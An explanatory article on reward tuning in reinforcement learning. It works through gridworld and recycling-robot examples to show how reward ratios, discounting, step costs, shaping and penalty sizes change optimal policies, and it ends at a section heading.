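# Reward tuning in reinforcement learning: why no general method exists for choosing reward magnitudes and penalties

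## Rewards, returns and what tuning means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical feedback. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent learns by adjusting its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. Researchers have trained programs in this way to play chess and Go and to make robots walk. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so the rewards alone define the task. Reward tuning is the work of choosing how large each reward should be.

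### A grid with a goal and a hazard

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and the rewards. Gao (2021) illustrates this in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* with a grid of three rows and four columns. A robot starts in the top-left cell. The bottom-right cell is the goal, with a reward of +1, and the cell directly above it is a hazard, with a reward of −1. Entering either one ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. Entering any other cell brings a reward of −0.04, a step penalty that represents time and energy. One inner cell is a wall. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the robot bumps into a wall, it stays where it is.

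Because of the slips, a fixed list of moves could take the robot almost anywhere, so it needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Policies differ in their return, the sum of the rewards over time: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its worth for each step of delay. Gao points out that one can also read this as a 10 per cent chance, at every step, that there will be no next step. In the grid, Gao sets γ to 1, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

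An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state onwards, and for the optimal policy in the grid Gao lists these values (each includes the 0.04 for entering the cell itself):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.705 (start) | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.388 |
| Middle row | 0.762 | wall | 0.660 | −1 (hazard) |
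| Bottom row | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.918 | +1 (goal) |

A short calculation gives the best action in any cell. In the third cell of the top row, moving left has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.655 + 0.1 × 0.660 + 0.1 × 0.611 = 0.6511. Moving down, which is the shorter way to the goal but runs past the hazard, has an expected value of 0.6323. The optimal policy therefore turns back and takes the longer route, but the difference is less than 0.02, so a modest change in the rewards can reverse the choice.

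### Which changes of reward are harmless

Some changes can never reverse it. If the designer multiplies every reward in the grid by 100, every return grows by the same factor and the ranking of policies stays as it was. Rewards of +100, −100 and −4 describe the same task as +1, −1 and −0.04. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general rule: scaling by any positive number preserves the set of optimal policies. (The overall scale can still affect how well a learning algorithm finds them.)

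Adding a constant c to every reward can change the ranking of policies when episode length varies. In a discounted task that never ends, the constant adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the ranking stays the same. In undiscounted episodes that always last T steps, it adds cT to every return, which also preserves the ranking. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a condition that covers both cases, which is that a shift is harmless if, from each state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Typical tasks with a goal or a failure state do not meet this condition, because the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts and therefore how many times it collects the constant.

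Returns are easy to calculate in a version of the grid without slips. The shortest route to the goal takes five moves, four at −0.04 and one at +1, for a return of 0.84. The shortest route to the hazard takes four moves, for a return of −1.12. The last two columns show how adding a constant to every reward changes these returns and that of a robot that wanders for 100 moves first.

| Behaviour | Moves | Original rewards | +0.1 on every reward | −3 on every reward |
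|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 5 | 0.84 | 1.34 | −14.16 |
| Wander for 100 moves, then the goal | 105 | −3.16 | 7.34 | −318.16 |
| Straight to the hazard | 4 | −1.12 | −0.72 | −13.12 |

If 0.1 is added to every reward, each extra move earns a net 0.06 and the best policy is never to finish. If 3 is subtracted instead, the penalty for each move is so large that the hazard, one move closer than the goal, becomes the better exit. Gao finds the same pattern in the grid with slips. When the step reward is positive, the optimal policy avoids both exits forever. When it falls below −1.6284, the robot heads from the top row for the nearest exit, even though that exit is the hazard. An agent receives zero reward after an episode ends, so adding a constant to every reward before then changes the value of ending the episode relative to continuing.

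One other kind of change is harmless in every environment. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only a term for the final state and a term for the starting state, and the agent cannot change where it started. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this addition preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other form of bonus on moves is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and adds that, in tasks that end, the term left over at the final state must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting Φ to zero in all terminal states ensures this.

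Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends at a goal, this potential is not zero in the final state, so the return includes an extra term that depends on how long the agent takes to reach the goal.

Since the overall scale of the rewards is arbitrary, a designer who tunes them is choosing ratios. The grid has three reward sizes, so there are two ratios to choose, such as the hazard penalty and the step penalty, each relative to the goal reward. Whether −1 is a large penalty depends on the other rewards.

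### Two jobs for one number

A reward serves two purposes that can conflict. It specifies the behaviour the designer wants by ranking some outcomes above others, and it guides learning by giving the agent feedback before it has found out how to succeed.

Knox illustrates this with a grid in which the designer wants the agent to reach a goal in the shortest average time. A reward of −1 per step until the agent arrives specifies this objective exactly, because the return is then the negative of the time taken. A reward of +1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for every other move gives an untrained agent useful feedback from its first move. But the return then counts moves towards the goal, and the agent can make an unlimited number of them by stepping back and forth without ever arriving.

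How much harm such a bonus does depends on its size. Add a bonus b for each approaching move to Gao's grid, again without slips. One step back and one step forward cost 0.08 together and earn b. With b at 0.05 the loop loses money, and the shortest route to the goal remains optimal. With b at 0.10 the loop makes a profit of 0.02 each time round, and the optimal policy never finishes. A designer who raises the bonus to speed up learning gets no warning on crossing 0.08. (A potential based on distance would avoid the trap, because it charges for each retreat what it pays for each approach.)

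The opposite failure is a reward that specifies the task well but is hard to learn from. With discounting, a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else gives faster routes a higher return. But in a large maze, the agent may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) lists this sparsity first among the pitfalls of reward design.

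Designers usually respond with reward shaping, adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on self-driving agents and judged that 13 used reward shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalizing it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages weaving, but it also discourages moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues suggest that shaping may be most harmful when it visibly speeds up learning but lowers the best performance the agent could ever reach, because the designer sees only the faster learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a typical result, in which a car quickly learns to keep its lane but then follows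 slow vehicles indefinitely.

### How many numbers a designer sets

Real tasks have many more than three reward sizes. Designers commonly write the reward as a sum of terms, each with its own coefficient, or reward weight. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), which trains one walking policy for all types of terrain, uses seven terms. Two are terminal terms for success and failure, which make up most of the reward. The other five apply at every step and cover things like motion, posture and foot contacts. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that walking rewards for humanoid robots have often had more than 20 terms. It uses fewer, partly because fewer terms are easier to tune, but keeps a small reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. This "alive" reward is the positive constant from the grid, but here it is useful because the designer wants the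 robot to stay on its feet, which makes episodes longer.

The weights in a single reward function can differ by a factor of millions. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a study of legged locomotion, lists its weights by robot, including eight for three four-legged models made by Unitree. The weight is 1.5 for matching the commanded forward and sideways speed, 0.75 for matching the commanded turning speed, −2.0 for vertical bouncing, −0.0002 for joint torque and −0.00000025 for joint acceleration. A term with a tiny weight can still matter, because the weight multiplies a physical quantity in its own units, and the square of a joint's acceleration can be a very large number. Some terms also contain other constants. The speed-matching reward is w · exp(−error²/σ²) with σ set to 0.5, so an error of 0.5 reduces it to about 37 per cent of its maximum. Changing σ would make the robot more or less tolerant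 of error at the same weight.

The ratios also don't carry over from one robot to another. For the G1, a humanoid from the same manufacturer, the weight on forward and sideways speed drops to 1.0 and the weight on turning rises to 2.0, which changes the ratio from 2:1 to 1:2. The G1's reward also includes a termination penalty of −200.

### The claim and its three readings

Whether a general method exists for choosing reward magnitudes depends on what the method would have to do, although such tables can suggest that none exists. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), a paper on automated driving, defines reward design by four components: a set of environments, a set of candidate reward functions, a learning agent, and a fitness function F that scores what the trained agent does. The task is to find the candidate whose trained policy achieves the highest expected score. F represents the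 true objective, which is what the designer wants, as distinct from the reward on which the agent trains. Under this definition, someone who claims that no general method exists could be denying any of three things.

**A rule for all environments.** On this reading, no fixed set of numbers, and no formula that ignores the details of the environment, produces the intended behaviour everywhere. Theorems can settle this claim, and two environments that require incompatible numbers are enough to disprove a proposed rule. The claim needs careful wording because some rules about rewards, such as positive scaling and potential-based shaping, do hold in every environment. These rules guarantee that a correct reward remains correct after it is changed, but they don't help find one.

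**An efficient search in one environment.** The designer may study or experiment with the environment, and the question is how much time and computation the search takes. If the MDP is small and fully known, one can often calculate suitable rewards, as we did above to find that looping becomes worthwhile at a bonus of 0.08. For a walking robot, the only way to test a set of weights is usually to train on it. Eight weights leave seven ratios, and trying three values of each takes 3⁷ = 2,187 training runs. *CARO* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run with a four-legged robot takes about four hours on a laptop with a single graphics card. The full search would take about a year at that rate, or 23 days at fifteen minutes a run. Exhaustive search is the crudest method, so these figures show why designers look for a better one but don't prove that one doesn't exist.

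Every search needs F, because without it there is no way to say that one set of weights turned out better than another. In practice, F is often missing. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* notes that in driving the true reward usually cannot be observed directly, only queried. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a proposed driving objective matches the interests of the people it affects. They list progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear and the passengers' experience among the outcomes such an objective might have to combine into a single number. A designer who writes F as a weighted sum of these has to choose ratios again, this time between the outcomes themselves, and training cannot supply those ratios.

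## How distances, step costs and discounting decide the best policy

An agent may head for the lesser of two goals even when the designer has decided that the other is worth twice as much. The agent maximises the return, which depends on the distance to each goal, the step cost and the discount factor as well as on the two rewards.

### A near goal and a far goal

An agent stands at a fork. One branch leads to a reward R₁ after d₁ steps, and the other leads to a larger reward R₂ after d₂ steps, where d₂ is greater than d₁. The episode ends at either goal, moves never slip and nothing else carries a reward. A reward R that arrives d steps from now is worth γ^d × R. (The formula in the previous section leaves the first reward undiscounted. Counting that way divides both values by γ and does not affect the comparison.) The far goal is better when

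γ^d₂ × R₂ > γ^d₁ × R₁.

Rearranging gives R₂/R₁ > (1/γ)^(d₂ − d₁), and taking logarithms gives a limit on the extra distance:

d₂ − d₁ < ln(R₂/R₁) / ln(1/γ).

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at 5 steps is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and a reward of 2 at 10 steps is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70, so the best policy goes to the far goal. Doubling the reward makes up for at most 0.693/0.105, or about 6.6, extra steps, and the far goal is only 5 steps further. If every distance doubles, the near goal is worth 0.35 and the far goal 0.24. The best policy then goes to the near goal, even though the rewards are the same, because the far goal is now 10 steps further.

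The same formula gives the switching point, the value of R₂ at which the two goals are equally good. With R₁ at 1, the switching point is 1.69 when the far goal is 5 steps further away, 2.87 at 10 extra steps, 8.2 at 20 and 194 at 50. A reward of 2 is therefore above the switching point on the original map but not on the doubled one.

Doubling every distance has the same effect as squaring the discount factor, so the designer could undo it by raising γ from 0.9 to its square root, about 0.949. This works only because every distance grew by the same factor. If the far goal alone moves from 10 steps to 12, its value drops to 0.56 and the near goal becomes the better choice.

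The discount factor alone can also reverse a choice. *Reinforcement Learning Exercises* (Busa, 2017) works through a textbook problem in which the agent makes a single decision at the start. Going up earns +50 and then −1 on each of the next 100 steps, while going down earns the same amounts with the signs reversed. Without discounting, up totals −50 and down totals +50. Discounting shrinks the later rewards more than the first one, and the two choices tie when γ is about 0.984. The best move is up when γ is 0.98 and down when γ is 0.99.

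When moves can go wrong at random, the discount factor γ also affects how much risk the agent accepts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) uses a grid beside a cliff, with +20 at the goal, −10 for falling off, −2 for each step near the edge and −1 for each step elsewhere. One move in ten goes in a random wrong direction. Changing only γ produces three different optimal policies. A small γ heavily discounts the distant +20, so the agent keeps away from the edge, while a large γ leads it to walk along the edge to reach the goal.

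### Step costs and giving up

Many designers charge for time directly. Suppose there is no discounting and every step costs c. A goal at distance d is then worth R − cd, and the far goal is better when

d₂ − d₁ < (R₂ − R₁)/c.

With c = 0.1, the limit is (2 − 1)/0.1 = 10 steps. On the original map, the near goal is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the far goal is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so the far goal is better. On the doubled map, both are worth 0.

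If the agent can end the episode at once with zero reward, quitting ties with both goals on the doubled map, where all three options are worth zero. On any larger map, both goals have negative value and the agent does best to quit. Quitting beats a goal when the total step cost exceeds the goal's reward, or d > R/c. If quitting carries a penalty p, the agent prefers to quit only when the goal is more than (R + p)/c steps away.

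The near goal is never the single best choice here, because both goals give the same reward per step of distance, 0.2. If the near goal were 4 steps away instead of 5, it would be the best choice for any step cost between 1/6 and 1/4. Below that range the far goal would be best, and above it the agent would quit.

Designers often combine discounting with a step cost. The later costs then shrink too, and a goal at distance d is worth γ^d × R − c(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ). Write K for c/(1 − γ), the discounted cost of walking forever. The value becomes γ^d × (R + K) − K, so the discounting rule applies again with K added to both rewards:

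d₂ − d₁ < ln((R₂ + K)/(R₁ + K)) / ln(1/γ).

With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, K is 1. The ratio inside the logarithm falls from 2 to 1.5, which lowers the limit from 6.6 steps to 3.8. The best policy on the original map is therefore to go to the near goal, although it was to go to the far one with discounting alone or the step cost alone.

| Setting | Map | Near goal | Far goal | Quit at once | Best choice |
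|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting only (γ = 0.9) | Original | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 | Far goal |
| Discounting only | Doubled | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0 | Near goal |
| Step cost only (c = 0.1) | Original | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | Far goal |
| Step cost only | Doubled | 0 | 0 | 0 | All three tie |
| Both | Original | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0 | Near goal |
| Both | Doubled | −0.30 | −0.64 | 0 | Quit |

If the designer multiplies both goal rewards by ten and changes nothing else, the limit under discounting stays at 6.6 steps, because only the ratio of the rewards matters. The limit under a step cost rises from 10 steps to 100, because it depends on the difference between the rewards.

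### Ten policies in one grid

In the grid from the previous section, with its +1 goal and −1 hazard, the best policy depends on risk as well as distance. The grid comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Making Complex Decisions* varies only the step reward r, which the robot receives in every ordinary cell, and describes the optimal policy for four ranges of r.

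When the step reward is below −1.6284, the robot heads for the nearest exit, good or bad. Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest route to the goal and accepts the chance of slipping into the hazard on the way. Between −0.0221 and 0, it takes no risks. In the two cells next to the hazard, it moves directly away, repeatedly bumping into a wall until a slip carries it somewhere safe. Above 0, it never leaves. Gao observes that the policy becomes more conservative as conditions improve.

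The usual step reward of −0.04 falls between these ranges, and the chapter mentions six other optimal policies without listing them. AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.7* has students find every threshold, with the hint that the value of any fixed policy is linear in the step reward r. This value is a + br, where a is the probability of reaching the goal minus the probability of reaching the hazard, and b is the average number of moves.

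A robot in the third cell of the top row can either turn back and go the long way round or take the shortcut past the hazard. Turning back takes 8.42 moves on average and ends in the hazard 2.6 per cent of the time, which gives an expected return of 0.948 + 8.42r, where r is the reward per move. The shortcut takes 4.13 moves on average and ends in the hazard 12.2 per cent of the time, which gives 0.756 + 4.13r. The two returns are equal at r = −(0.948 − 0.756)/(8.42 − 4.13) = −0.0448. If the penalty per move is larger than 0.0448, the shortcut is better because saving about four moves outweighs the extra risk.

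Repeating the calculation for every cell gives nine switching points, which separate ten policies, the same total as the textbook's four plus six.

| Switching point | What changes as the step penalty shrinks past it |
|---|---|
| −1.650 | In the cell beside the hazard, the robot makes for the goal instead of entering the hazard. |
| −1.564 | In the third cell of the top row, it takes the shortcut to the goal instead of heading for the hazard. |
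| −0.731 | At the start, it goes down, away from the hazard, instead of right, towards the shortcut. |
| −0.453 | In the top-right corner, it tries to get out instead of stepping into the hazard. |
| −0.085 | In the second cell of the top row, it goes back through the start instead of on to the shortcut. |
| −0.045 | In the third cell of the top row, it turns back instead of taking the shortcut. |
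| −0.027 | In the cell beside the hazard, it pushes against the inner wall, so that no slip can reach the hazard. |
| −0.022 | In the top-right corner, it pushes against the outer wall for the same reason. |
| 0 | Everywhere, it stops trying to leave. |

The textbook prints two of the boundaries as −1.6284 and −0.4278, but the exact values are −1.650 and −0.453. The second is easy to check, because the two moves open to a robot in the corner are equally good exactly when the cell to its left is worth −1, which happens when the step reward is −0.453.

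The standard step reward of −0.04 lies in the narrow band between −0.045 and −0.027. Hahsler's *MDP*, an online notebook that solves the grid in code, lists the value of every action for this step reward. The margin of less than 0.02 already calculated for the third cell of the top row also occurs in the cell beside the hazard and in the top-right corner. The next few policy switches happen in these three cells.

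The table applies to undiscounted episodes with no time limit. With γ at 0.9, staying forever is worth only r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r, so the robot gives up the goal only when r exceeds 0.1. A time limit can also change the best move. In the textbook chapter's example, a robot in the third cell of the top row with three moves left must take the shortcut to have any chance of reaching the goal. With 100 moves left, it has time for the safe route.

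### The shape of the set of suitable rewards

Instead of asking which policy a reward produces, a designer can start from a policy and ask which rewards make it optimal. Ng and Russell described this set in 2000. In an environment with finitely many states, and with γ below 1, a policy π is optimal exactly when every action a satisfies

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is a column of rewards, one for each state. Each row of the matrix P_π corresponds to a current state and gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows π. P_a is the corresponding matrix for taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entries are the expected numbers of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying it by R therefore gives V, the value function of π. The condition then becomes P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state, which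 means that the agent can never gain by taking action a once and then returning to π.

In the grid this comes to 27 inequalities, one for each of the three alternative actions in each of the nine ordinary cells. Each is linear in the rewards, so the rewards that satisfy all 27 form a region whose flat sides pass through the point where all rewards are zero. The region contains every positive multiple of any reward function in it, which is the scaling rule from the previous section. It also contains any average of two reward functions in it, so each of the grid's ten policies is best over a single unbroken range of step rewards.

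The fork has two rewards, R₁ for the near goal and R₂ for the far one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the far goal is optimal when R₂ ≥ 1.69R₁, so the boundary on a plot of R₂ against R₁ is a straight line through the origin. Doubling the distances steepens that line to R₂ = 2.87R₁. If the designer keeps R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 2, the optimal goal therefore changes from the far one to the near one.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, turn such inequalities into a method for computing rewards. They describe each state by features, which in this grid are ordinary cell, goal and hazard, so there are only three numbers to find. D(s,i) is the expected discounted amount of feature i that the agent meets from state s under the target policy. D_a(s,i) is the same quantity if the agent takes action a first. Their condition is

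Σᵢ D(s,i)R(i) ≥ Σᵢ D_a(s,i)R(i) + δ,

for every state s and every action a other than the target one. The margin δ is the amount by which the target action must win. Without it, setting every reward to zero would satisfy all the inequalities, since every policy is then optimal. A linear program, a standard optimisation routine, searches for rewards between −1 and 1 that make δ as large as possible. For their target policy in the grid, and with a further condition meant to speed up learning, it returned −0.0223 for each step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for the hazard.

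The region of reward functions that make the target policy optimal can be very small. Sowerby and colleagues also drew about ten million random reward functions for this grid, giving each state its own reward between −1 and 1, and only 5,000, or 0.05 per cent, made the target policy optimal. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2022) found that ranking the rewards for the three kinds of cell correctly does not guarantee the target policy either, and proposed a stricter three-tier rule for the same grid.

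The linear program is a clear counterexample to the claim that suitable rewards cannot be computed, but it requires the designer to know every transition probability and the right action in every state. A designer who knew the right actions could simply program them, and designers mostly use reinforcement learning because they don't know them.

### A robot that stops working

In *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Farsang and Szegletes (2021) solved a small model exactly and varied one reward at a time. An office robot collects empty drink cans, and its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. After a search on a high battery, the battery stays high with probability 0.3 and otherwise becomes low. A search on a low battery may run it flat. Someone then has to rescue the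 robot, and it receives a rescue penalty instead of the search reward. A search earns 1, recharging earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

In one experiment, a robot earned 0 for waiting, and searching on a low battery had a 0.6 probability of not running it flat. When the reward for being rescued was below about −0.67, the best policy was to recharge a low battery. Above that threshold, it was better to keep searching and accept the rescues. The threshold depends on the probabilities used. When Farsang and Szegletes varied the probabilities with the rescue reward fixed at −3, recharging was usually best, but searching was better when the risk of running flat was low enough.

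In another experiment, they fixed the rescue reward at −3, cut the chance of surviving a low-battery search to 0.1 and varied the reward for waiting. The optimal policy changed twice:

- Below about 0.55, the robot searches on a high battery and recharges a low one.
- Between 0.55 and 1, it searches on a high battery and waits on a low one.
- Above 1, it always waits.

A robot that waits forever on a low battery earns 10w, where w is the reward for waiting. One that recharges and goes back to searching earns an expected 5.52. The two are equal at w = 0.552, which explains the switch at 0.55.

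Waiting never recharges the battery, so in the middle range the robot makes about 1.4 searches on average, drops to a low battery and then waits forever, even though a search still gives a higher reward than a turn of waiting. Raising the waiting reward from 0.54 to 0.56 cuts the long-run share of time the robot spends searching from about 59 per cent to zero.

### Continuous values and discontinuous policies

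*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), motivated by the training of language models, analyses such jumps in general. It treats the values of actions separately from the policy that depends on them. The optimal values change continuously with the rewards. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal action value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε when γ is 0.9 and 100ε when γ is 0.99.

When every state has a single best action and the set of actions is finite, a small enough change in the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. These rewards lie inside a region where the same policy is best. At the edge of the region, two actions tie for best in some state, so even a small change in the rewards can change the best policy.

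Xu proves this by constructing the change that causes the jump. He raises the value of one of two tied actions by a small amount ε, then works backwards through the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to its immediate reward and the values that follow, to find a reward function that yields the new values. This function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, yet the raised action is now the only best one, however small ε is. Choosing at random between tied actions does not remove the jump, because an agent that chose each of two tied actions 50 per cent of the time now chooses one of them 100 per cent of the time. However, a tiny change can only make an action the sole best one if it was already tied for best.

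Xu also proves that the jump disappears under entropy regularization, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. The policy then shifts gradually, but the agent sometimes takes the worse action. With discounting only and a bonus weight of 0.1, the agent at the fork would choose the far goal 74 per cent of the time on the original map and 26 per cent on the doubled one, so the distances still determine which goal it favours.

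### Whether a jump matters

Two policies earn the same return at a switching point, so an agent that ends up just on the wrong side of one loses almost no training reward. A designer who cares only about that reward therefore has little reason to worry. Xu's bound on values has a counterpart for fixed policies, and together they imply that if no reward changes by more than ε, the old optimal policy falls short of the new optimum by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

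The designer, however, cares about the true objective, and two policies with equal training reward can differ widely on it. In the grid, the switch at a step reward of −0.731 changes the robot's first move. With a step penalty of 0.73, the robot goes down from the start, takes 6.3 moves on average and ends in the hazard 3.6 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 0.74, it goes right, takes 5.9 moves on average and ends in the hazard 18.9 per cent of the time. At 0.74, the safer policy would have lowered the return, about −3.75, by only 0.004.

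The recycling robot is similar. It stops searching when the waiting reward rises from 0.54 to 0.56, but this change can't be detected from its expected return, which rises only from 6.13 to 6.20 when it starts with a high battery.

Two policies can also have similar returns from the start but very different returns from other states. Hahsler hand-wrote a simple policy for the grid that always goes down to the bottom row and then right. In simulated runs from the start, it averaged 0.70, against 0.74 for the optimal policy at a step reward of −0.04. From the top-right corner, it averaged −0.87 because going down from there leads straight into the hazard, while the optimal policy is worth 0.43 there.

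The objection holds when the training reward is the true objective. If the designer had measured the values of a move, an accident and a success on a common scale, and the correct penalty per move was 0.731, then saving 0.4 moves would exactly offset the extra accidents and the two policies would be equally good. But a step penalty is more often a guess, and a designer who picks 0.7 or 0.8 as a round number for time and energy has no reason to expect that choice to also set the accident rate at 3.6 or 18.9 per cent.

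## How large a penalty has to be

Even a designer who cares about preventing accidents more than anything else cannot always rely on a very large penalty. In some environments it works, and raising it further does not make the best policy worse. In others, the agent gives up the task or keeps causing accidents.

### One certain contact or a small chance of many

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with two routes to a goal. The first always passes through a bad state for one step, such as a bump against a table, before reaching the goal. The second usually avoids bad states, but with probability p the agent enters one and stays there forever. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal without entering a bad state. Only the second route can achieve this, with probability 1 − p, so it is the right choice whenever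 p is below 1.

The goal pays 1, each step in a bad state costs r, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. On the first route, the contact comes after one step and the goal after two, so the route is worth 0.64 − 0.8r. On the second, the goal contributes 0.64(1 − p). An agent that gets stuck pays r on every step, which costs r(0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 4r in total, so this route is worth 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr. The second route is better when

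(0.8 − 4p)r > 0.64p.

For p below 0.2, this means r must exceed 0.64p/(0.8 − 4p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.1 and 0.48 at p = 0.15. At p = 0.2 the left side is zero, and above 0.2 it is negative for every positive r, so no penalty makes the agent choose correctly. Above 0.2, raising the penalty only makes the right route look worse.

This happens because the return includes a penalty for every contact, while the designer only cares whether any contact occurs. After discounting, being stuck forever counts as 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 contacts, so a one-in-five chance of getting stuck carries the same expected penalty as one certain contact. For other discount factors, the limit on p is 1 − γ. Raising γ to 0.99 to give later rewards more weight therefore lowers the limit to 0.01.

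At p = 0.3, the agent would choose correctly if each step in a bad state gave it a reward greater than 0.48. Littman and colleagues point out that this amounts to rewarding the agent for bumping into things.

The result also depends on both bad states having the same penalty. If the designer sets a penalty of 1 for the passing contact and none for the trap, the first route is worth −0.16 and the second is worth more for every p. But to do this, the designer has to know in advance which bad state is the trap.

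### Charging only for the first contact

Littman and colleagues' remedy is to charge the penalty only once. In an MDP the reward cannot depend on earlier events unless the state records them, so the agent needs one bit of memory that shows whether it has already touched a bad state. Getting stuck then costs 0.8r instead of 4r, and the second route is better when

r > 0.8p/(1 − p).

| Probability of getting stuck | Penalty needed if charged at every step | Penalty needed if charged once |
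|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.042 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.089 |
| 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 0.19 | 3.04 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | none works | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | none works | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | none works | 7.20 |

A large enough penalty now exists for every p below 1, but the size needed still depends on p and grows without limit as p approaches 1. For example, a penalty of 1 is enough at p = 0.5 but too small at p = 0.6.

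The designer could also use the memory to withhold the goal reward after any contact, as the temporal logic proposed in the same paper effectively does. The first route then earns nothing, so the designer needs no penalty. Ending the episode at the first contact has the same effect, because an agent that touches a bad state then never reaches the goal.

### A penalty for every task in an environment

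*ROSARL*, by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, studies environments in which every disaster ends the episode. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes the optimal policy safe, whatever the task's rewards are. A policy is safe here if it minimises the probability of disaster, which may still be above zero.

Their bound uses two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the longest expected time to finish, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish eventually. The controllability, C, measures how much the agent's choices alter the chance of disaster. It is the smallest non-zero difference in that chance between two policies starting from the same state. (The comparison has to leave out policies that choose at random, since mixing two policies could make the difference as small as one likes.) If all task rewards lie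 between R_min and R_max, a penalty is large enough when it exceeds

D(R_max − R_min)/C.

When R_min is at most zero and R_max is at least zero, a riskier policy can earn at most D × R_max before penalties, and a safer one earns at least D × R_min. Taking risks therefore gains at most D(R_max − R_min). The riskier policy's chance of disaster is also at least C higher, so it loses at least C times the penalty more on average. If the penalty exceeds D(R_max − R_min)/C, this extra loss always outweighs the gain.

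Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a shortcut or a long way round. The shortcut takes one step but ends in disaster with probability 0.1. The long way takes ten steps and is safe. The robot receives g for reaching the goal, −P for disaster and −0.1 for any other step. The expected return is 0.9g − 0.1P for the shortcut and g − 0.9 for the long way, so the long way is better when P exceeds 9 − g. The diameter is 10 and the controllability is 0.1.

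| Goal reward | Penalty this task needs | Penalty given by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 110 |
| 5 | 4 | 510 |
| 10 | none | 1,010 |

With no reward at the goal, the bound is close to the true threshold. As the goal reward rises, a smaller penalty is enough, because a disaster also keeps the robot from reaching the goal. The bound rises, however, because the range of rewards is wider and the bound has to cover every task with rewards in that range. In one such task, the robot receives 10 for a successful shortcut and −0.1 for every step of the long way, including the last, and the penalty has to be above 100.

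In its 2023 form, the theorem correctly stated that any penalty above the bound makes the optimal policy safe for all task rewards. It also stated that any smaller penalty makes the policy unsafe for all task rewards. The table contradicts this second claim, because the robot takes the safe route with no penalty when the goal reward is 10. The code repository for the 2023 paper, geraudnt's *rosarl*, still describes the Minmax penalty as a strict threshold, but the later version of the theory gives a lower and an upper bound on it. The later version also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently in every case.

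The bound can be very loose even in a small environment. In Gao's grid, every policy that finishes ends at the goal or the hazard, so the choice between policies depends only on the ratio of the step penalty to the gap between the goal and hazard rewards. With a gap of 2, the robot stops taking avoidable risks when the step penalty falls below about 0.022. With the usual step penalty of 0.04, the gap must therefore exceed 3.6, which means a hazard penalty of about 2.6. The bound gives more than 300, because D is at least the 8.42 moves of the policy that turns back in the top row, and C is at most that policy's 2.6 per cent chance of ending in the hazard.

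### Estimating the penalty during training

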